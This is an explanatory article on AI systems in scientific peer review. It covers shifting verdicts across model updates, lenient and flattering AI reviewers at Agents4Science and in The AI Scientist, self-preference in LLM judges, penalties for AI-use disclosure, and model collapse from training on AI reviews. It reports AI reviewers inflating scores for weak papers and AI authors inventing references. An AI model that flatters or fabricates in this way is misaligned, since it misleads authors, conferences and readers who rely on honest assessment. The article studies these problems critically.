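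AI reviews also change when a company updates its model. Guo had 20 models review the same 24 ICLR 2027 submissions. Claude Opus 4.6 raised concerns about novelty in 18% of its reviews, while the Claude models from Opus 4.7 on did so in 46% to 83%. Concerns about significance appeared in 42% of reviews by Gemini 3.8 Flash but only 8% of those by Gemini 4 Hydrogen. These percentages are rough because there were so few papers, but verdicts also changed sharply in a larger sample of 183 randomly chosen submissions. Opus 4.6 favored accepting 62% of them. Opus 5.5, released seven months later, favored accepting 10%, all of which Opus 4.6 had also favored.

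Much of that change came from differences in the criticisms rather than from stricter scoring of the same criticisms. Guo removed the scores from both versions' reviews and had GPT-6.1 Sol rate the remaining text without seeing the papers. Its ratings favored accepting about 36% of papers based on the Opus 4.6 criticisms and 1% based on the Opus 5.5 criticisms.

If thousands of reviewers rely on one AI product, an update can shift what they all look for at once. Individual reviewers also change their minds about what matters, but at different times. Reviewers who use different companies' models should repeat each other less. For example, the Gemini 4 models reported mathematical or technical errors in 33% to 62% of their reviews, while Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 reported none.

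### Agreement and real flaws

Greater overlap could be an improvement. Every reviewer ought to notice a paper's worst flaws, and LLMs may be helping reviewers find flaws they used to miss. Gusev did not measure whether the shared criticisms were correct, so the ICLR figures are consistent with this explanation too. LLMs do find real problems. Guo used GPT-6.1 Sol to check the weaknesses listed by Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 against the text of 30 papers. It rated 87% of Opus 4.6's criticisms and 83% of Opus 5.5's as supported, though this is only one LLM's assessment of other LLMs' work.

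Kim and colleagues' expert ratings of *Nature*-family reviews allow a partial test of whether agreement is a sign that a flaw is real. If it is, AI criticisms that a human reviewer also made should be correct more often than those that no human made. The scientists judged 84.4% of the shared criticisms and 81.8% of the others correct, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the correct criticisms, they rated 63.5% of the shared ones and 57.6% of the others as significant. So agreement between a human and an AI reviewer was a modest sign of importance and hardly a sign of correctness. In 28 comments, the scientists listed repetition among the AI reviewers as a weakness.

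Agreement between two AI reviews should count for even less, because models trained on similar data probably share biases, as Baumann and colleagues point out. If two reviewers use the same LLM and it misreads the paper, both reports may contain the mistake.

The drop in the number of different problems, from 19.9 to 19.0 per three reviews, is also ambiguous. The lost criticisms may be minor, such as complaints about typos, or they may include objections that only a specialist would make and that could change the decision. Gusev has released the extracted problems and their groupings, so experts could rate the shared and unshared criticisms of the same ICLR papers to find out which kind is disappearing.

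## When AI reviewers judge AI-written papers

The studies so far cover papers that were mostly people's work. When an LLM writes the paper, an AI reviewer may miss the LLM's mistakes or favor text that resembles its own. The evidence for this favoritism at real conferences is weak, but there is better evidence that some AI reviewers are too lenient toward weak papers. That leniency helps AI-written papers because so many of them are weak.

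### A conference for AI authors and reviewers

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI system as its first author and used AI systems for the first round of review. Its organizers, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), describe the process in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*. They received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. Three LLMs (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) each reviewed the remaining 253, following the same instructions and scoring from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4.0 then went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. After considering both kinds of review, the organizers accepted 48 papers.

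The LLMs disagreed widely about the papers' quality. GPT-5's scores averaged 2.30, Claude's 3.0 and Gemini's 4.23. The organizers averaged the three scores, so a paper could reach the 4.0 cutoff and advance with a 6 from Gemini and a 3 from each of the others. On the papers that experts read, their scores differed from GPT-5's by an average of 0.91 points and from Gemini's by 2.73. Since the top score is 6, the experts' scores must have averaged about 3.3 or less, unless they often scored papers far above Gemini. The AI panel therefore probably passed many papers that a human expert would have scored below the cutoff.

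The organizers had tried to prevent this. Before the conference, they revised the instructions to raise the correlation between LLM and human scores on ICLR papers from 2022 and 2025. But correlation measures how similarly two reviewers rank papers, so a reviewer that scored every paper three points too high could still correlate perfectly with human reviewers.

Some of Gemini's reviews were flattering. One called a paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected that the authors had either not finished the experiments or reported only the favorable ones. The AI reviewers also caught mistakes. All three noticed that one paper's abstract did not match its contents, and one reviewer found a statistic that was 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table.

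A separate automated check searched the web for every reference and found no problem in 111 submissions (about 44%). It flagged at least one reference in each of the others. A failed search doesn't prove that a reference is invented, but some human co-authors also complained that their AI systems had made up references.

According to Bianchi and colleagues, human reviewers found some of the work technically correct but lacking in creativity. A later experiment suggests one reason. In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, Si, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the earlier work behind each of 152 top-rated ICLR 2026 papers, along with a general research direction, and compared its ideas with the published ones. In a hand-checked sample of 20, the agent had formed 17 of its ideas mainly by combining elements of the papers it was given, while the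 human authors had formed none of theirs that way. An LLM that applied the same test to all the agent's ideas classified 78.4% of them as recombinations. The comparison puts the agent at a disadvantage, because it used a model from 2025 and its ideas were compared with those in some of the conference's best papers. But if AI authors do tend to recombine existing work, AI reviewers are poorly equipped to criticize this, since participants in the AAAI pilot complained most often that the AI reviews were bad at judging novelty and importance.

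No human expert reviewed the 174 complete papers that the AI reviewers screened out, so the conference has no evidence of how many of them were good, although it has some evidence of how many weak papers the AI reviewers let through. Having experts read even 20 of the rejected papers, chosen at random, would have given a rough estimate of how many were good.

The same gap affects what the conference can show about AI authors. Authors reported that AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage for 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better papers had more human involvement. But LLMs did most of the selecting, so the difference may partly reflect their preferences. The difference is also only about four papers, so it could be due to chance.

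### The AI Scientist's automated reviewer

At Agents4Science, a person at least read every accepted paper, but a research group that generates hundreds of papers may rely on an AI reviewer's score alone. The AI Scientist, a system that produces machine learning papers from the first idea to the finished manuscript, includes an AI reviewer. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) built this reviewer to evaluate the system's output in bulk, as they describe in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*.

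Their Automated Reviewer uses an LLM, o4-mini, to review a manuscript five times with the same prompt, which includes NeurIPS's reviewing guidelines. The same LLM then acts as area chair and combines the five reviews into one decision. The system works only from the text of the finished paper and doesn't search the literature or see the experimental logs.

To validate the reviewer, Yamada and colleagues compared its decisions with ICLR's. They used 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, whose outcomes o4-mini might have seen in training, and a second set from 2025, whose outcomes it could not have seen. For a human comparison, they used the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, treating one committee's decisions as correct and calculating how well the other committee matched them.

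| | Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted papers it also accepted | 48% | 83% |
| Share of rejected papers it also rejected | 83% | 48% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |
| F1 score | 0.49 | 0.67 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the first two rows, and on that measure the Automated Reviewer is as good as the human committee. But the human committee rejected about half of the papers it should have accepted, while the Automated Reviewer accepted about half of the papers it should have rejected. If a conference accepts 32 of every 100 submissions, as ICLR did in 2025, a reviewer with the Automated Reviewer's error rates would accept about 62, including 35 that the conference rejected.

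The higher F1 score is even less impressive than it looks. F1 ignores correctly rejected papers, so it tends to favor lenient reviewers. ICLR had accepted 44% of the papers in the 2025 set, so a program that accepted every paper would have scored 0.61, well above the human committee. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is inexact because the two conferences' papers differ.

The Automated Reviewer's leniency also depends on its prompt. When Yamada and colleagues told it to reject papers when in doubt, it wrongly accepted 18% of rejected papers instead of 45%, but wrongly rejected 41% of accepted papers instead of 15%. Balanced accuracy hardly changed. Whoever writes the prompt therefore influences how many AI-written papers pass.

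Yamada and colleagues then used the Automated Reviewer to measure progress. They had The AI Scientist write papers with 11 LLMs released between 2023 and 2025, and found that papers written with newer LLMs earned higher scores. Scores also rose when the system had more computing power for its experiments. They conclude that future versions of the system will be substantially more capable.

That may well be right, but the scores alone can't establish it. The validation used conference submissions, nearly all written by people, and AI-written papers can go wrong in other ways. Yamada and colleagues list faulty implementations of the main idea and inaccurate citations among The AI Scientist's common failures. A reviewer that sees only the manuscript cannot tell whether the code did what the text describes. The scores could have risen in the same way if newer LLMs had become better at describing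 experiments but no better at running them. Jiang, Feng and colleagues found in *BadScientist* (2025) that AI reviewers can accept even fabricated papers.

The argument is circular because rising scores are evidence of better papers only if the reviewer can judge such papers, and more scores from the same reviewer can't show that it can. Checks by people avoid this problem. Yamada and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organizers' consent. The workshop's reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers were AI-generated, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough to be accepted at a workshop that took 70% of submissions, and the researchers withdrew it as planned. The other two scored too low to be accepted. The team itself judged one of the three papers good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

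This is good evidence that the system can sometimes produce an acceptable workshop paper, although people first picked the most promising candidates, choosing from 136 ideas for one paper. But the workshop result is not evidence for the upward trend, because the team submitted no papers by older or weaker LLMs for comparison. The developers also read some of the papers, and for one version of the system they ranked two LLMs in the same order as the Automated Reviewer did. A stronger test would have outside experts rate randomly chosen papers from old and new LLMs without knowing which was which.

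Other developers have tried to replace human ratings with more AI reviewers. *Prompt-to-Paper* (2026) describes a system that writes bioinformatics manuscripts. Its developers asked three LLMs that had played no part in the writing to score five of the manuscripts. The average score was 7.39 out of 10, and the LLMs largely agreed on the ranking. The developers took this as encouraging evidence that the differences in quality were real and that their own automated scorer was roughly right. But Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers of ICLR papers agreed with each other much more than with people, so three LLMs could agree on a ranking that human experts would reject.

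The problem becomes harder when the reviewer's comments also guide the next draft. *AppliedScientist* (2026), which has one AI system revise papers in response to another's reviews, addresses this better than most. It first tested its reviewer on ICLR papers. The reviewer's scores had a correlation of 0.571 with the average human rating, and it matched the conference's decision 76.2% of the time. *AppliedScientist* also used some reviews only for evaluation, without showing them to the revising system. This guards against revisions that raise scores only from the reviewer that guided them, but not against revisions that raise scores from AI reviewers in general, because the evaluation reviews also came from AI.

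### LLM-assisted reviews of LLM-assisted papers

Circular evaluation is a greater concern if AI reviewers also prefer AI-written papers. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, looked for this preference in more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They estimated LLM use with the word-frequency method of Liang and colleagues, and counted a paper or review as LLM-assisted if the estimate exceeded 15% of the text. Their main results come from ICLR 2024 and 2025, because the NeurIPS and ICML data include few rejected papers. The table shows average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

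| | Human review | LLM-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| LLM-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

LLM-assisted reviews gave higher scores to papers whether or not they were LLM-assisted, but the increase was 0.38 points larger for those that were. This looks like favoritism, and adjusting for differences between research areas barely changed the result.

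The four averages come from different papers, so Sharma and colleagues took the 10,945 papers that had received both kinds of review and compared the scores within each paper. This way, a paper's quality affects both sets of scores. LLM-assisted reviews scored human papers 0.24 points higher than human reviews did, and LLM-assisted papers 0.34 points higher. The apparent favoritism shrank from 0.38 points to 0.10, and the remaining difference could be chance.

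Even the remaining 0.10 more likely arises because LLM-assisted reviews give weak papers higher scores, and more of the LLM-assisted papers were weak. Sharma and colleagues set aside one human review of each paper and used its score as a rough measure of quality. Among papers that this reviewer had scored 3 or lower, LLM-assisted reviews gave scores 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human ones did, but the gap disappeared as quality rose. About 52% of the LLM-assisted papers were in this lowest group, compared with 28% of the human papers. If LLM-assisted reviews add 0.45 points to any weak paper, whoever wrote it, the difference in the share of weak papers would alone produce an apparent preference of about 0.11 points.

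This is an example of confounding, in which a third factor, here paper quality, creates a misleading link between two others. Papers with LLM text were more often weak, and LLM-assisted reviews were more lenient toward weak papers, so those reviews seemed to favor LLM text. Among accepted papers, few of which were weak, Sharma and colleagues found no significant preference for LLM text at any of the three conferences.

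Human reviewers scored LLM-assisted papers almost a full point lower than other papers, and prejudice against LLM prose may explain some of that gap. But if human reviewers had marked papers down for their style and reviewers who used LLMs had not, the two groups should have disagreed more about LLM-assisted papers than about other papers. When both groups reviewed the same paper, they disagreed only slightly more if it was LLM-assisted.

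The study makes a large preference unlikely, but it could have missed a small one. The breakdown by quality included only 333 LLM-assisted papers, and only 131 of them were in the two middle groups, where a small preference matters most. One analysis found a preference of about half a point among middling papers, but it compared different papers and controlled for quality with a single human score, which is a noisy measure. Comparing reviews of the same papers showed no significant preference in any quality group. The word-frequency method probably also mislabeled some papers, which would make any real preference look smaller.

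### Rating compression

To see how an LLM reviews without human involvement, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review 540 papers from ICLR 2025. It gave almost all of them a 6 or a 7, regardless of how human reviewers had rated them. They call this use of a narrow part of the scale rating compression, and it can look like favoritism. A reviewer that gave every paper 6.5 without reading it would score human papers about 1.4 points higher than the human reviewers in the table above did, and LLM-assisted papers about 2.4 points higher. It would then seem to prefer LLM-assisted papers by almost a full point. GPT-4o's apparent preference was 0.63 points in the full ICLR sample and vanished among accepted papers.

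For a conference, score compression is the more serious problem. Area chairs could correct for a known preference, but they can't recover a ranking from scores that barely differ. People who submitted LLM-assisted reviews distinguished strong papers from weak ones much better than GPT-4o did. Perhaps they overruled the LLM's scores, or used the LLM only to write up their own opinions.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models do better. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three newer models with human reviewers on 300 submissions to ICLR 2026. All three gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones, but they still used a narrower range of scores than the human reviewers. None of the models' scores distinguished papers chosen for talks from those accepted only as posters, though the human scores did.

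Newer models also vary in how lenient they are. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* reports how six AI reviewers rated 150 submissions to ICLR 2027. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 96% of them a weak accept or better, while Claude Haiku 5.5 rated only 7% that highly. How AI-written papers fare at a conference could therefore depend mostly on which model its reviewers use.

Area chairs use LLMs too. By the same word-frequency method, 49% of the area chairs' summaries at ICLR 2025 were LLM-assisted. When reviewers' scores were similar, the odds of acceptance were about 24% higher for papers with an LLM-assisted summary. Leniency in the LLM does not seem to explain this, because when GPT-4o made decisions from the reviews by itself, it accepted only 19.1% of 230 papers, while ICLR had accepted 46.5%. Sharma and colleagues suggest that area chairs may find acceptances easier to hand to an LLM and write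 the rejections themselves.

### Do models prefer their own text?

Laboratory experiments can test for favoritism more directly because researchers know which model wrote each text. In a typical experiment, an LLM sees two anonymous answers to the same question, one of which is its own, and judges which is better. Many models choose their own answer more often than an impartial judge would, a tendency known as self-preference.

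This simple count has two weaknesses. A strong model may choose its own answers because they are better. Researchers can deal with that by looking only at questions the model got wrong. But those questions were probably hard for the model, so it may also be guessing when it judges them. Guessing will often lead it to choose its own wrong answer, even if it has no preference for its own work.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found a way to separate guessing from self-preference. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how often the judge chose that one instead. Self-preference is the difference:

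P(judge chooses its own wrong answer) − P(judge chooses another model's wrong answer)

They reran four earlier studies with this control, and only 51% of the earlier results remained statistically significant. On a reading test, for example, Llama 4 Scout had chosen its own wrong answers 35.3% of the time, but only 6.5 percentage points of that was self-preference. Llama 3.1 8B had chosen its own wrong answers 33.5% of the time, but it chose other models' wrong answers even more often. Self-preference remained in some cases. On a test of general helpfulness, 22.9 of Gemma 2 9B's original 43.5 percentage points were still self-preference.

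The direction of the bias also varies between models. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models on answers of equal quality. Eight favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers. A paper written with a given model therefore won't necessarily get an easy review from the same model.

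When an LLM favors its own writing, hiding the author's name does little to remove the bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every LLM that judged medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside LLM judges did, even though the answers were unnamed. The LLMs also favored answers from other models in their own family by about as much. Revealing the names slightly reduced the effect. The judges evidently responded to something in the text rather than to the author's identity.

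Labels alone can still bias an LLM judge. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had LLMs evaluate selections that they or other models had made, so that writing style could not reveal the author. Without labels, self-preference disappeared. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labeling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

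These experiments mostly use short answers, and a preference between two paragraphs may not carry over to scores for whole papers. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* cites one study that is closer to conference reviewing, in which LLM reviewers rated complete LLM-written papers higher than human-written ones. But the LLMs in that study worked alone, and Sharma and colleagues found no clear sign of the same preference in reviews that people had submitted.

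### Rewritten papers and AI-use statements

Rewriting a paper without changing its research is a cleaner way to test whether AI reviewers reward LLM prose. Baumann and colleagues had LLMs rewrite 60 papers from ICLR 2026 without adding experiments, and AI reviewers then scored both versions. The rewritten versions scored an average of 0.45 points higher on a scale from 1 to 10, and the increase appeared across different combinations of rewriting and reviewing models.

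One objection is that clearer papers deserve higher scores. Baumann and colleagues reply that most of the changes were stylistic, and that many of the more substantial ones were interpretations the experiments did not support. This supports their view that the science did not improve, but the papers may still have become easier to read. Scores from people who had read both versions would help settle how much of the 0.45 points was undeserved.

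The GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did. Baumann and colleagues consider this consistent with self-preference, since GPT models had rewritten the papers. But GPT reviewers might respond more strongly than Claude to polished prose, no matter who writes it. Having Claude rewrite the papers too would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

*Style over Substance?* (2026) tested how the confidence of a paper's writing affects the scores it gets from six LLM reviewers. The reviewers scored 504 ICLR papers in versions that expressed more or less confidence than the originals. All six gave the less confident versions lower scores than the originals, and two, GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3, gave the more confident versions significantly higher scores. This preference is worrying because authors who honestly describe the limits of their results will often sound less confident.

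The rewriting also made papers more alike. Baumann and colleagues compared the abstracts and introductions of the 60 papers using embeddings, as they had done for reviews. The average similarity between two papers rose about 6.5%, from 0.497 to 0.529. AI reviews of different papers already resemble one another more than human reviews do, and if authors start writing for AI reviewers, their papers may become more alike too.

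AI reviewers reward some of the effects of LLM writing, but they penalize authors who admit that AI did most of the research. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* tested this by changing only the required AI-use statement in each of its 150 ICLR 2027 submissions. Statements that AI had helped with writing, code or research made no significant difference compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI. All six reviewers gave lower scores when the statement was that AI had done everything. The drop ranged from 0.22 to 4.12 points on a 0-to-10 scale, depending on the model and on whether it wrote a review first. Unlike the other statements reporting AI use, this one had no line in which the authors took responsibility for the paper, which may explain part of the penalty.

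Three of the six reviewers gave significantly lower scores in response to a more realistic statement that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments while the authors reviewed each step. Gemini 4 Argon took off 0.48 points when asked only for a score. In a simulated conference where one AI reviewer made all the decisions, these penalties caused it to reject 8% to 18% of the papers it would otherwise have accepted, in addition to those it would have rejected anyway on a second reading.

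Readers have good reason to be more careful with experiments that an AI agent ran, but these AI reviewers lowered their scores without checking the code or the data. Authors who expect such a reviewer have an incentive to let an LLM polish their paper and to understate what else it did. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* suggests that conferences keep requiring the disclosure statement but consider not showing it to the AI reviewer.

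## What happens when AI reviewers learn from AI reviews

Companies train LLMs mostly on text from the web, where ICLR posts its reviews. An AI-generated review from this year can help train the models that reviewers will use a few years from now. Some developers also train specialized AI reviewers on the ICLR archive. If LLMs wrote about a fifth of the reviews for ICLR 2026, as Pangram estimated, anyone who trains on that year's reviews is partly training on LLM output. The resulting models might write reviews that are even more alike, and those would enter the archive too.

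Outsiders can't easily tell whether this has already affected any commercial LLM, because companies rarely disclose their training data. The evidence comes from experiments in which researchers set up the loop themselves.

### Model collapse

Model collapse is the decline that can occur when each generation of models trains on the output of the one before. Rare outputs tend to disappear first. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) summarizes two causes given by Shumailov and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2023. A finite sample leaves out some unlikely outputs, and a model may be too simple to capture everything in its training data.

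To illustrate the first cause, suppose one review in 1,000 objects that a paper's central question makes no sense, and a model raises the objection at exactly that rate. If the model writes 1,000 reviews, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the objection. A successor trained only on those reviews would then have no example of it to learn from. Real LLMs can produce criticisms that were not in their training data, so the loss would be less complete in practice.

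Collapse depends on whether the original data is kept. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained series of small language models on short children's stories. When each new model trained only on stories by the previous one, errors on test stories rose with each generation, and by the tenth, one model was writing sentences such as "She said goodbye her mom and said goodbye." Errors stayed level or fell when the researchers kept all the earlier stories and added the new ones.

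They also worked out why in a much simpler linear model. If each generation's data replace the last, every generation adds the same amount of squared error, *c*, and the total after *n* generations is *nc*. If the data accumulate, then at generation *i* the newest batch makes up only 1/*i* of the training set. Its random mistakes shift the fitted model by about 1/*i* as much, which adds about *c*/*i*² to the squared error. The total is *c*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which stays below about 1.65*c* for any number of generations.

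This result is reassuring about average error but less so about rare outputs. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with images of faces, accumulating data slowed the decline without stopping it, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. AI reviewers might similarly stop raising objections that only one specialist in the field would make.

Theorists disagree about how much generated data is safe. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed that, in a statistical model, collapse is unavoidable when training only on generated data but can be avoided if the share of generated data stays below a certain maximum. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a stricter result, in which as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving. Theorists disagree partly because they define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and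 colleagues consider it avoided if errors stay bounded, even if the model would have been better without the generated data.

ICLR's older reviews will stay online, so reviewing is closer to the case in which new data are added to old data instead of replacing them. But a review from 2021 offers little guidance on a topic that emerged in 2026, and reviews of new topics come from the years when reviewers have used LLMs most.

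Developers could filter out the generated reviews. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) proposes using an AI-text detector to choose which training samples to keep. This would be unreliable for reviews, because detectors disagree widely about how many reviews involve an LLM and miss LLM-generated criticisms that a reviewer has reworded. The original assessments that ICLR now requires from reviewers who use an LLM might be a better source of human judgement, if reviewers write them honestly and the conference keeps them.

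### One round of training on generated reviews

*When AI Reviewers Train AI Reviewers*, by Ho, Liu and colleagues, tests how training on AI-generated reviews affects an AI reviewer. The researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small LLM from Meta, on ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2023, nearly all written by people without ChatGPT. They had this reviewer generate reviews of ICLR 2024 papers, then trained four copies of it further on 2024 reviews. The generated reviews made up 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of each copy's new training data, and the rest came from the conference. All four copies were trained on the same number of reviews with the same settings.

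Each successor then wrote three reviews of each of 2,000 papers kept out of training. To measure how widely the ratings varied, the researchers calculated their entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of reviews that gave a particular rating. Entropy is 0 if every paper gets the same rating, 2 if a reviewer uses four ratings equally often and 3 if it uses eight. They compared the text of reviews using embeddings, with the distance between two reviews defined as 1 minus the similarity of their embeddings.

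| Generated reviews in training | Ratings of 3 | Ratings of 6 | Rating entropy | Distance between reviews of the same paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.1% | 33.4% | 2.31 | 0.159 |
| 33% | 8.9% | 43.3% | 2.14 | 0.153 |
| 100% | 11.2% | 40.0% | 2.18 | 0.142 |

The fall in entropy from 2.31 to 2.18 is like going from five equally common ratings to four and a half. Much of the change was at the low end of the scale, where a 3 means rejection. When the conference's own reviewer had given a 3, the AI reviewer gave a 5 or 6 in 68.5% of cases, up from 54.7%. Training on generated reviews thus made the AI reviewer more lenient toward weak papers, a fault that many AI reviewers already have.

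A developer who ran only a standard accuracy test might conclude that the generated reviews had done little harm. The successor trained only on generated reviews matched at least one of a paper's official ratings 72.5% of the time, compared with 74.6% for the one trained on none.

The text of the reviews changed less than the ratings did. Ho and colleagues say that reviews of the same paper became about 11% more similar, but that figure is the fall in the distance between them, from 0.159 to 0.142. Similarity itself rose only 2%, from 0.841 to 0.858. Reviews of different papers also became about 5% less spread out. For one paper on generating videos, the successor without generated training data named a method that the paper should have compared with its own. The successor trained only on generated reviews repeatedly complained that the results were "not convincing enough".

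Embeddings reflect style as well as substance, and nobody checked whether the criticisms that disappeared were correct. More varied reviews aren't necessarily better, as the researchers acknowledge, because the added criticisms can be wrong. The shift in ratings of weak papers is stronger evidence of harm because it moved the AI reviewer's ratings away from the verdicts of the conference's reviewers.

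The ratings narrowed at least as much with 33% generated reviews as with 100%, so keeping a majority of official reviews did not prevent the change. This doesn't contradict the finding that real data can prevent collapse, because that finding is about whether errors keep growing over many generations. The similar results at 33% and 100% make it hard to say how the effect depends on the share of generated reviews. The reported margins of error cover only the variation from generating the reviews again, so some of the difference between successors could be due to chance in training. Some official 2024 reviews were themselves LLM-assisted, which probably made the measured effect of the generated ones smaller.

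General-purpose models wrote much less varied reviews to begin with. Without training on ICLR reviews, Llama's three reviews of a paper had an average distance of only 0.075, and those of a larger model, Qwen3.6, had 0.048. Most people who use an LLM to review probably use a general-purpose chatbot, so the similarity of one model's answers may be a bigger problem today than anything the loop adds. Different users' prompts would bring back some variety, though.

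### A second round and a partial repair

To see whether the effect builds up, the researchers repeated the loop with two of the successors, one trained on no generated reviews and one trained on 33% generated reviews. Each wrote new reviews, and the researchers trained a new set of successors for each, using the same four shares of generated reviews as before.

When the second round used only official reviews, the two lines wrote almost equally varied reviews, so one round of official data was enough to undo the earlier loss of variety. When the second round included generated reviews, the line that had already trained on some wrote more uniform reviews than the other. Its reviews of the same paper were 3.0% closer together when generated reviews made up 33% of the second round's data, 5.1% closer at 66% and 7.9% closer at 100%.

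Ho and colleagues conclude that earlier exposure makes a model more susceptible to homogenization. But each model wrote the reviews that its successors trained on, so the second line may have become more uniform just because its training reviews were more uniform, a simpler explanation that they partly acknowledge. The experiment covers two rounds with one small model and one conference, and it can't show whether the narrowing would continue or level off after ten rounds.

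The researchers also tried to restore variety without retraining the model, using a method called activation steering. An LLM represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. Across 500 papers, the researchers calculated the average difference between the model's activations for an official review and for its own review of the same paper. They then added a quarter of that difference to the activations in the model's last layer whenever it wrote a review.

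Steering recovered nearly half of the lost agreement with official ratings but only about an eighth of the lost entropy, raising entropy from 2.184 to 2.201. Reviews of different papers became slightly more varied, but reviews of the same paper became even more alike. The distance between them fell from 0.142 to 0.132, perhaps because steering pushes every review in the same direction. This makes steering a poor fix for a conference that wants several independent opinions of each paper.

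Steering also requires human reviews as a target. The team built a practical system, TrustReviewer, by training Llama on 112,743 official reviews and adding steering. Those reviews run through 2025, so they almost certainly include many that an LLM helped write.

### Dividing the work of science

These experiments measured how varied the reviews were, but not how less varied reviews affect a field. Philosophers of science have studied the related question of whether researchers in a field can agree too much.

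Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray images of it or build models by guesswork. They all agree that X-rays are more likely to work, so they all use X-rays, and they still haven't found the structure. Each chemist made a sensible choice, but the community would have done better to divide its efforts.

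In one version of Kitcher's mathematics, *n* researchers using a method succeed with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort and *k* sets how quickly the probability approaches *p* as researchers are added. Each new researcher adds less than the one before. Suppose there are 20 chemists, *k* is 0.2, and *p* is 50% for X-rays and 30% for model-building. If all 20 use X-rays, their chance of success is 49%. If 11 use X-rays and nine build models, it is about 70%, assuming, as he does, that only one of the methods can work.

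Kitcher suggests that ambition can produce this division. If a prize goes to whoever finds the structure, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it, each of the 20 X-ray chemists has about a 2.5% chance. The first to switch to model-building would have about a 5.4% chance. Selfish chemists would therefore divide between the methods, while chemists who cared only about using the best method would all choose the same one.

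Peer review has no role in Kitcher's model, but the incentive he describes depends on it in practice. A chemist will switch to the less popular method only if others will publish and fund the work. If most reviewers used AI systems that all rated model-building poorly, the first chemist to switch to it could expect rejection everywhere, and the incentive to switch would disappear.

Kitcher's example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force could move continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway. Kitcher thinks geology was better off because they persisted, even if the evidence at the time was against them.

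### Agreeing too early

A community can also lose a good idea through bad luck. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) gives the example of four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment and a new one. The old treatment is well understood, so only tests of the new one provide evidence about which is better. Each researcher works on whichever treatment seems more promising.

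| Researcher | Initial probability that the new treatment is better | Works on | Probability after sharing results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | Old | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | Old | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | New | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | New | 0.46 |

The new treatment really is better, but C and D each get a slightly discouraging result. Such a result has a 40% chance of occurring if the treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse, so both will get one 16% of the time even when the treatment is better. Once all four have heard both results, each thinks the old treatment is probably superior, so nobody tests the new one again and nobody discovers the mistake. If D had not heard about C's result, D would have put the probability that the new treatment is better at about 0.56 and run another test, which might have corrected the error.

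Zollman then simulated groups of up to about a dozen researchers, with 10,000 runs for each type of network. Groups in which everyone saw everyone else's results settled on an answer fastest. Groups arranged in a ring, where each researcher saw only two neighbors' results, were slower but more often right. In the ring, a run of unlucky results misled only a few people, and the others kept testing the better treatment.

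This result depends heavily on the success rates and the size of the group. Zollman had given the better option a success rate of 50.1%, against 50% for the other. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations with a wider range of values. For ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points when the better option's success rate was 51%, and it vanished at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank as groups grew. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group was right 99.1% of the time and took an average of 20 rounds, while the ring was always right but took an average of 1,977.

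So limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard, the group is small and data are scarce. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues argue that other remedies are better, such as demanding more evidence before anyone drops a theory or having some researchers keep exploring both options. But in all the models they discuss, a community needs a period of diverse opinion before it settles on an answer. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, similarly concludes that diversity helps with difficult problems and makes little difference to easy ones. He cites several experiments in which groups of people searching for good solutions sometimes did better when they knew less about each other's attempts.

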